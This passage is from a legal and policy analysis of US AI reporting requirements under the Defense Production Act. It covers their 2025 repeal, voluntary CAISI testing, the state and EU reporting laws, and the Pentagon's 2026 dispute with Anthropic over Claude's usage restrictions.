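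The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. But companies routinely file factual reports with regulators, and courts accept such requirements more readily than orders to express an opinion. The order's four interim subjects did not include political or religious content. The item on using software "to influence real or virtual events" was vague enough to be stretched to cover political persuasion, but it appears to have been about models that act through other systems. Turner Lee thought the critics were confusing government surveillance with holding companies accountable.

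A free-speech claim would have been more plausible if BIS had used its open-ended fourth topic to ask how a company's chatbot answers questions about elections, and stronger still if officials had then pressed the company to change the answers.

The worry about trade secrets was more practical. Mace reminded the hearing that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She also quoted a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give hostile states a target list. These risks were a good reason to improve BIS's security. They were only weak evidence that the reports were illegal, because Section 705 has no exception for trade secrets and protects them through its confidentiality rule.

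### Why nobody sued

Bullock pointed out that a challenge would probably have had to come from a company required to report. The leading developers showed no interest in bringing one and had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports, more time to answer, clearer definitions and better security. OpenAI went further and wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself.

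The trade groups did not dispute BIS's legal authority either. SIIA supported the aims of the 2023 order. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) begins with appreciation for BIS's efforts, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented only on the frequency, burden, clarity and confidentiality of the reports. Legal opposition came mainly from Republican officials and free-market groups, who would not have had to file reports.

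If a developer had sued, the government would probably have found the reports on computing clusters easiest to defend, since they resembled BIS's usual questions about production capacity. Reports on training plans and the security of model weights would also have been fairly easy to defend, because they showed which models would be available to defense manufacturers and whether an enemy could steal them.

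The requirement to report red-team results was more open to legal challenge. The government could justify asking about software vulnerabilities because they bear on a model's military value. It would have had more difficulty explaining how a test of whether a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon would guide a decision under the Act. The best answer is probably that officials might use the Act to fund vaccines or other countermeasures. The proposed power to ask about other safety matters indefinitely had the weakest legal basis.

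Bullock thought it would be hard to make a reasonable argument against the rule's legality. That seems right for the January survey and most of the rule, but he was too confident about the rule's open-ended parts. His article does not discuss *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine.

### Whether the reports were a good idea

Critics also argued that the reporting rule was bad policy, even if it was lawful. Thierer argued that burdens on American developers would help China and other rivals, which the order did not bind. Chilson predicted that some companies would keep their models below the threshold to avoid reporting, or would move abroad. The attorneys general thought the process would discourage development and entrench the largest companies.

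These critics sometimes described a much heavier burden than Biden's order imposed. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, and Mace said that they had to hand over their secrets daily, but the order required neither.

It also seems unlikely that a company would give up a better model, or leave the country, to avoid paperwork. Moving a training run overseas might not have worked, since the proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, though a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary might have escaped it. The rule was unlikely to entrench large companies as long as its thresholds exempted nearly all start-ups. Mehra acknowledged that figures for the cost of compliance were not readily available, so the argument about innovation rested mostly on general principles.

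It is harder to say whether secret reports would have made anyone safer. The attorneys general complained of a "governmental black box", because the administration had not explained how it would use the information. Outsiders could not check whether a company's tests were good or whether officials had understood them. A company also would not have lost customers over a bad result, as it might have if the result had been published.

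Some of the material had to stay secret, because it would be dangerous to publish a full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack, or the details of a company's defenses against theft. Officials could still have used such reports to warn the agencies that protect power grids, or to decide which models the military should avoid. Bullock also expected BIS to learn what safety information to collect and how to interpret it, which would help with any later regulation. All these benefits depended on capable officials reading the reports and acting on them.

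The two sides disagreed most about what should happen after an alarming report. Section 705 did not let officials stop a release, so their quickest option would often have been to call the company and ask it to wait. Someone worried about biological weapons might see that call as the main benefit of the reporting system. The attorneys general had warned about this kind of private pressure, and because the reports were secret, the public might never have learned of the call.

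## The repeal of January 2025 and the reporting that remained

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the instruction behind the AI survey and the proposed quarterly rule, but it left section 705 of the Act in place. Over the next sixteen months, the federal government relied on companies that volunteered their models for testing. The binding reporting duties came from California, New York and the European Union.

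### The repeal and the reasons for it

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which was 59th on the list. In the opening section, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gives no particular reason for revoking the AI order.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), used stronger language, blaming Biden's order for "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It also attributed the repeal to the order of 23 January, though the repeal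 took place on 20 January.

None of these documents mentions the Defense Production Act or safety test reports, let alone the argument that the Act did not allow Biden to demand them. The complaint about ideology fits other parts of the 2023 order better, since the interim list of test subjects contained nothing on bias. The complaint about burdens is also hard to apply to the reports, which BIS expected to take the whole industry only 5,000 hours a year. The reporting requirement seems to have ended mainly because it was part of a long order that Trump had promised to revoke.

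In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It says the 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word for the reporting requirement, because BIS had sent out one survey and had proposed the permanent rule but not finalized it.

Trump also had to notify Congress, because the 2023 order had amended an older order on cyberattacks that was based on a declared national emergency. In his letter of March 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed the revocation and said that the cyber emergency remained in effect.

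### The proposed rule and the survey answers

Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Executive Order 14179 therefore required three White House officials to review every agency action taken under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If that would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

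The quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal, so it bound nobody and needed no exemptions. BIS could not sensibly have issued it unchanged after the repeal, because the draft text, in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), names the 2023 order as one of its three legal sources, alongside the Act and President Obama's 2012 delegation order. BIS could have deleted the reference and relied on the other two, but issuing the rule would still have contradicted the new president's policy. In October 2024, Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration decided to scrap it.

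BIS appears to have abandoned the rule without formally withdrawing it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in April 2026, though its copy of the text dated from November 2024. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the fiscal year to September 2025. The Commerce Department's entries include a change to firearms licenses and the removal of a purchasing form, but not the AI rule. The omission is weak evidence, since BIS could have withdrawn the rule later or not counted the withdrawal as a deregulatory action.

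An administration that wanted quarterly reports would probably have to publish a new proposal, because the public comments on the earlier one date from 2024 and BIS had presented the rule as a way of carrying out an order that has since been repealed.

The government has not said what happened to the answers companies gave in 2024. Neither of Trump's January orders required BIS to return or destroy them, and federal records law generally stops agencies from discarding records at will, so BIS probably still has them. The secrecy rule in section 705(d) protects the answers independently of Biden's order, because it covers information that the government obtains under that section.

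The answers would be of limited use now. A training plan from early 2024 describes a model that its developer has since released, replaced or dropped, and the security measures may have changed too. The answers might help officials compare what companies said they would build with what they later built, but only if someone at BIS kept working on them. BIS still listed a frontier AI assessment among its studies in 2025, but that does not show that it sent companies further questions.

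### Why section 705 survived

Trump's two January orders left the Defense Production Act in force, since a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by executive order. Both orders state that they do not affect the authority granted by law to executive departments. Trump also did not revoke the 2012 order that delegates the president's survey powers to the secretary of commerce. The BIS survey regulations date from 2015, eight years before Biden's order, and did not depend on it.

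Trump or a later president could therefore order another AI survey. BIS sent out the first one 88 days after Biden signed the 2023 order, and it now has that questionnaire to start from.

The requirement in section 705 to check first for existing data could cause more trouble than it did in 2024. The Commerce Department's testing center has since evaluated dozens of models, so a company might argue that the department already has the data it needs. BIS could reply that it cannot get the center's results, though that would sound odd because both belong to the same department. But the center's tests would not show where a company's computing clusters are or what it plans to train next, so BIS could more easily justify a survey on those subjects.

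Section 705 will also expire unless Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) identifies four sections of the Act that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them.

The surviving power covers information, but it is much less clear that it covers the models themselves. In May 2026, when the administration was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the Act was an unlikely legal basis for making companies take part. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the Act. The title's inspection power is usually understood to cover books, records and property, and they doubt that the government could use it to make a company hand over a model.

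That argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against a new survey. Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the Act to require model testing, but he required companies to report tests they had already done. They also accept that the Commerce Department may use Title VII to assess industries. A questionnaire like the January 2024 one would stay close to that use, while an order to deliver an unreleased model to government scientists would go well beyond it.

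### Voluntary testing from 2024 to 2025

The Commerce Department had begun building a separate source of information before the repeal. In August 2024, two weeks before BIS proposed its rule, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first of their kind, let the institute receive major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate them. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes as not legally binding.

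For a few months, the department had both compulsory reports and voluntary testing. Trump's repeal removed the order that required the reports but did not end the memoranda, which were agreements with the companies.

The institute's future was uncertain, however. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presenting the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", as Tom's Hardware reports. The center kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. It also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier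 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a good deal to do. Among other things, it was to:

- help write guidelines that federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations;
- bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods;
- study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor their answers; and
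- help gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

The plan did not bring back compulsory reports. It says that whether and how to release an open model is "fundamentally up to the developer". But it also points out that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. BIS had given much the same reason for wanting companies' test results under the quarterly rule. The two administrations disagreed less about the risk than about whether companies should have to provide the information.

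### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the center evaluate the companies' models before release, study them afterwards and carry out related research. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

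Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply the testers with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. A written report to BIS might not have made clear whether a company had tested its model with refusals on, whereas CAISI's staff can check for themselves. Specialists from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, take part in the testing.

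By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total does not show how many evaluations took place before release, how long the testers had, or whether any company changed a model because of what they found. The government did not publish the agreements' detailed terms, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had promised to submit every major model or could choose which ones to submit.

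Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website. On 11 May the old address produced an error message, and it later redirected visitors to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. Deleting the page did not cancel the agreements, but it left the public with less information about a program whose terms were already secret.

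The program also depended heavily on the White House. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI director after four days. He had given up Anthropic equity to take the post, but White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him. Congress had not given the center a permanent legal basis, so a president or commerce secretary could have closed it or changed what it tested without a vote in Congress.

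Ball and Frazier thought voluntary testing could still work. They proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with any model that had significant new abilities. If its staff found a serious cyber threat, they would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others fix their systems. They argued that companies would agree because none would want to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a government test, and because cooperation might prevent compulsory testing.

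This account is plausible for the largest developers, and all five companies with agreements had reputations to protect. It is less convincing for a company with little to lose or one rushing to overtake a rival. The five did not include Meta, which had trained one of the largest open models of 2024, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part.

The administration itself had doubts about relying only on goodwill. The day before the announcement, news broke that it was considering reviewing new models before release, prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune observed that officials who had criticized Biden's oversight were now considering broadly similar policies. The order Trump signed in June kept the arrangement voluntary.

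### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

American developers no longer have to report to the Commerce Department, but California, New York and the European Union have each adopted a law that requires reports from developers of the most powerful models.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds for compute and revenue | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
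| What developers report | A safety framework; a report on each new model; summaries of risks from their own internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | A safety framework; reports on new models; serious incidents within 72 hours | Notice that a model meets the threshold, within two weeks; technical documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay |
| Who receives it | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities also receive some incident reports |
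| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is closest in scope to the repealed federal requirement. It uses the same compute threshold but counts compute from later fine-tuning toward the total, which avoids one of the gaps in the BIS proposal.

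The law focuses on catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and the state can penalize them for not following it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers send the incident reports to the state privately, and if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

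This partly closes the loophole in Biden's interim text, under which a company that ran no tests had no results to send. A large developer in California can still choose its own tests, but it must publicly explain its approach and follow it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Its main additions are the shorter deadline for incidents, the larger fine for repeat violations and a dedicated office to oversee developers.

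The European law goes further than either. It covers American companies that offer their models in the EU, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and protect them against theft. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, restrict a model or order it off the European market. Section 705 did not let BIS restrict models or order them off the market. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million under the European law, compared with a maximum of $10,000 for defying a BIS survey.

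Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law but can show that it does in another way.

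In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for national legislation to override state AI laws he considered harmful to innovation. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also wanted federal regulators to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order did not release companies from California's requirements. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, American law would require less reporting than it does now.

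### What Washington no longer receives by right

These laws replace some of the information that Biden's order required, but most of it goes to other governments or to the public in shortened form:

| Information the 2023 order required | Who can now obtain it under the three laws |
|---|---|
| Plans to train a very large model | The European Commission, if the developer intends to offer the model in the EU |
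| Who owns and possesses the model weights | Nobody specifically |
| How the developer protects the weights | The public, in outline; the European Commission, in more detail |
| Red-team results | The public, as summaries; the European Commission, in more detail |
| The location and power of large computing clusters | Nobody |

The reports on computing clusters were lost most completely, because the state and European laws regulate developers and their models and place no comparable duty on a cloud company that only rents out chips. Federal officials can still estimate a datacenter's size from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but they cannot check those estimates against a sworn or legally required answer unless they send out a new survey.

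The loss of red-team results is smaller. Federal officials can read the public reports, and CAISI's own tests are in some ways better evidence than a company's account. California may also pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. But a public summary leaves out the most dangerous details, which a biodefense official would most want to see and could have requested under the 2023 order.

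The example of Northfield, the imaginary developer used to explain the quarterly rule, also illustrates how the duties fit together. In this example, Northfield has annual revenue of $1 billion and sells its models in Europe. It trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations from June to September 2026, bought a large new cluster that September, and plans to release the model on 10 January 2027.

Northfield would have had to notify the European Commission by about the middle of June, because it knew when training began that the model would pass the European threshold. California would have required no notice of the training run. Once Northfield's staff began using the model internally, the company's regular summaries to California would have had to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Northfield would have had to publish its report on the model by the release date, when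 New York's law would have been in force for nine days.

After the repeal, a company would not have had to tell the federal government about its training run, computing cluster or test results. If it had an agreement with CAISI, federal testers might have spent several weeks with the model before January. If it had refused an agreement and BIS had sent it no new survey, the government would have had to wait for the public report.

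## The Act in 2025 and 2026: lapse, renewal and the threat against Anthropic

Any new federal reporting duty for AI companies would depend on the Defense Production Act staying in force, and since late 2025 Congress has renewed the Act for only a few months at a time. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act against Anthropic to obtain its AI model Claude on the military's terms.

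### Expiry and renewal

Section 717 of the Act, its sunset clause, sets a date on which most of the law expires. Some past extensions lasted five or six years, but the recent ones have been much shorter:

| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Annual defense law for fiscal year 2019 | 30 September 2025 |
| Funding law of November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense law of December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
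| Stopgap funding law of 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Congress missed the first of these deadlines, so most of the Act lapsed from October to November 2025. The previous lapse listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) ran from October 1990 to August 1991.

The 2025 lapse affected defense contractors mainly through Title I, which lets agencies put their orders ahead of a company's other work. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. During the lapse they could not award new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. Companies still had to carry out the rated contracts they already held. They also kept their protection from lawsuits by customers whose orders they had delayed, because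 the section of the Act that provides it does not expire.

The latest extension of the Act is one sentence in a long government funding law. It moves the Act's expiry date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law's temporary funding for federal agencies runs out on the same day. President Trump signed the law the day after the House took it up, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress had apparently not extended the Act again by December 5.

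### What a lapse would do to a reporting duty

Section 705 would expire with most of the Act, but its terms extend the power to demand information for two more years. If the Act lapsed on 11 December 2026, the government could argue that it kept this power until December 2028.

A company could reply that the sunset clause ends the whole of section 705, including the provision for two more years. This argument seems weak, since that provision would then have no effect. A better argument is that the information must help officials administer the Act, and during a lapse there is less of the Act to administer. Officials could still justify questions about existing rated contracts, but would have more trouble justifying a broad study of the AI industry to guide powers that the president no longer had. If Congress seemed likely to renew the Act within weeks, a court might accept that officials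 were preparing for the renewal.

The clause that preserves existing contracts would probably not help the government. It covers any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" under the Act, and a company does not enter into a duty that a regulation imposes on it.

The 2025 lapse would have raised this problem if BIS had finalized its quarterly rule. Northfield, the imaginary developer, would have had a notice due on 15 October 2025, two weeks after the Act expired. Its lawyers would probably have told it to file anyway. Filing would have taken some staff time, while willful refusal could have led to prosecution if a court later decided that section 705 had survived.

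In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. If BIS makes the survey compulsory under section 705 and the answers are due during a lapse, a manufacturer could also question whether it has to reply.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

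Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

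News organizations reported the threat the same day, but their sources described it differently. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that a senior defense official wanted to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". The sources for Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a plan to use the software even if the company did not agree. The first version could mean changing the model, while the second might mean only ignoring the contract. The difference matters because the government has a much stronger legal case for the second.

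Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act. No order under the Act seems to have followed, so Anthropic never had to challenge one in court.

### Supplying a product and supplying information

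Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of the Act, which had relied on Title VII's power to gather information.

| | Title I | Section 705 (in Title VII) |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can demand | Goods and services, and priority over other customers | Answers, reports, records and inspections |
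| Use with AI | The Pentagon threatened to use it in February 2026 | BIS used it for the survey of January 2024 |
| What an AI company might have to do | Provide its model on the government's terms | Report how it tested the model and what it found |
| Effect on the model | Possibly none, or possibly retraining | None |
| Main legal limit | The demand must promote national defense | The information must help administer or enforce the Act |

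The Pentagon could have used section 705 to investigate one part of its disagreement with Anthropic. Amodei had said that Claude's training and testing showed it was not ready for autonomous weapons. Officials could have demanded the test results, checked how often the model made mistakes, and decided whether he was right. But section 705 would not have let the Pentagon override the contract, even if the results had shown that Claude was reliable enough. That would have required Anthropic's agreement or a power like the one in Title I.

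Biden's reporting requirement would have made it a little harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Rozenshtein points out that a demand could still be unlawful even if the Act covers AI.

Some of Biden's Republican critics had argued that the Act is for getting things made rather than for supervising companies. By that argument, an order to supply software to the military fits the Act better than a demand for safety reports. But Rozenshtein notes that such an order intrudes far more on the company's business, and an order to remove safeguards would not obviously increase production.

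### Whether Title I could reach Claude's safeguards

Title I lets the president put government orders first, which for an AI company might mean serving the Pentagon's requests before other customers'. Nobody in this dispute questioned that power. But Title I also lets him make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. Presidents have used the allocation power so rarely that there is little precedent for applying it to software.

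#### Removing the contract terms

If the Pentagon had demanded the same Claude without Anthropic's two prohibitions, the government would have argued that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. The regulations on priority orders normally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could also have relied on the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions.

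Anthropic would argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier defended the legality of the AI reports, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

The facts that the California court later set out also help the government on this point. The military used a special version called Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used it or enforce the two prohibitions by technical means. The prohibitions were promises in a contract, so Anthropic could have dropped them without changing any software.

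A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods, whereas Claude Gov was custom-built for sensitive government work. This argument seems weaker, because the Pentagon routinely puts priority ratings on its contracts and many of the things it buys have no civilian market.

Anthropic could have relied more on the Act's scarcity requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, current law requires the president, before using Title I, to find among other things that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These tests suit aluminum better than software, which a company can copy cheaply, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to an AI model.

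The Pentagon's statements on scarcity conflicted. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. But Claude was then the only model the military used on classified systems, and a defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". The government could have cited the official's statement to show that it needed Claude, and Anthropic could have cited Hegseth's in response.

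#### Retraining the model

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Developers train some safeguards into a model so that it refuses certain requests whatever the contract says. Removing them requires more training and new tests, and the result looks much more like a new product.

Government agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have argued that the Act can force a company to make things it does not normally supply. James Baker, the former judge who studied the Act's possible uses for AI, replied that if Congress intended this, it should have said so clearly. The regulations partly support him. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A court might reach the same result through the major questions doctrine.

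The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. The government could describe retraining Claude as developing such an item.

Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it sought. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in court procedure. The Pentagon would have had a stronger case because the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel companies.

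Anthropic could also have objected under the First Amendment. If choosing how a model responds is editorial judgment, the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The objection is stronger against forced retraining than against a requirement to report test results, because a company that reports results has to disclose only facts.

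Because refusing a Title I order can be a crime, a company that received one would probably have complied under protest and immediately asked a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. Until then, officials could have benefited from the legal uncertainty, since a company might give in to a threatened order without knowing whether a judge would uphold it, though Anthropic did not give in.

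### The court rulings

Anthropic then sued in two courts over the supply chain designations, which Hegseth's department had made under two separate laws. The lawsuits did not concern the Act.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage on 26 March 2026 and on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was part of her reasoning. A Title I order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

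The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other designation, which a divided panel upheld on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and, as the judges read it, does not require hostile intent. The panel also concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations, even though the company could not reach the model after delivery.

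The appeals court's reading makes the two threats of February easier to reconcile, because a model can be very useful to the military and still have limits that officials consider a risk. But if some of those limits come from Claude's training, dropping the contract terms might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. The Pentagon might have had to demand retraining, the demand for which its case under Title I was weakest.

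*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing. Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, and the other remains in force. Neither court had to decide whether Title I could have applied to Claude's safeguards.

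### The DPA Modernization Act

The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim responded to the threat by warning that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Act still had bipartisan support in the House Committee on Financial Services, which voted 41–0 on 15 April to advance the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688). The bill would extend most of the Act to 30 September 2031.

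The bill would also restrict Title I. The president can now use its priority powers when he considers them necessary or appropriate for national defense, subject to the Act's other conditions. The bill would let him use them only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. Under that limit, Hegseth would have had to connect his demand for Claude to one of these.

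That might not have been difficult, because Trump had confirmed in 2025 that the national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect, and Axios reported that Claude seemed to be ahead of its rivals in offensive cyber abilities. A demand for unrestricted use in surveillance or autonomous weapons would have been harder to present as a response to that emergency, but a president can declare a new one.

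The bill would make smaller changes to the power to demand information. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer to $100,000, which is still small for a leading AI developer, and make the same increase for officials who disclose confidential answers. It would also stop the president from using this power to obtain sensitive personal information. BIS could still ask for red-team results but would have to be more careful with questions about individual testers.

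The bill would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. This could help a future president who wanted AI safety reports, because it would be easier to explain why the government needed to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That explanation was one of the weaker points in the government's case for the 2024 reports.

The bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of federal agencies that now mainly reports on the use of Title I. The subcommittee would study how new technologies affect work essential to national defense, and how agencies and industry could use them to save resources or fill gaps in supply. It would choose which technologies to cover after considering AI and five other fields, including biotechnology and semiconductors. The Congressional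 Research Service's account of the bill describes no new duty on AI developers to report to the subcommittee or to BIS.

No senator had introduced a matching bill by 13 August. The stopgap law signed in September left out the proposed reforms and changed only the Act's expiry date. If Congress does not pass H.R. 7688 before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

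## Pre-release review and incident reports, June to December 2026

While Congress extended the Defense Production Act a few months at a time, the White House set up other ways to learn about powerful AI models. In June 2026 President Trump invited developers to give the government early access to new models. This was officially voluntary, but that same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In October Trump's officials told developers to report security incidents. They called the reports compulsory but named no penalty for companies that failed to file them.

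### The order of 2 June

The 2026 order is mainly about hacking. Much of it directs agencies to protect computer systems against attackers who use AI, and the benchmarks it calls for measure only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The 2026 order does not mention biological weapons, which came first on the 2023 order's list of topics for testing.

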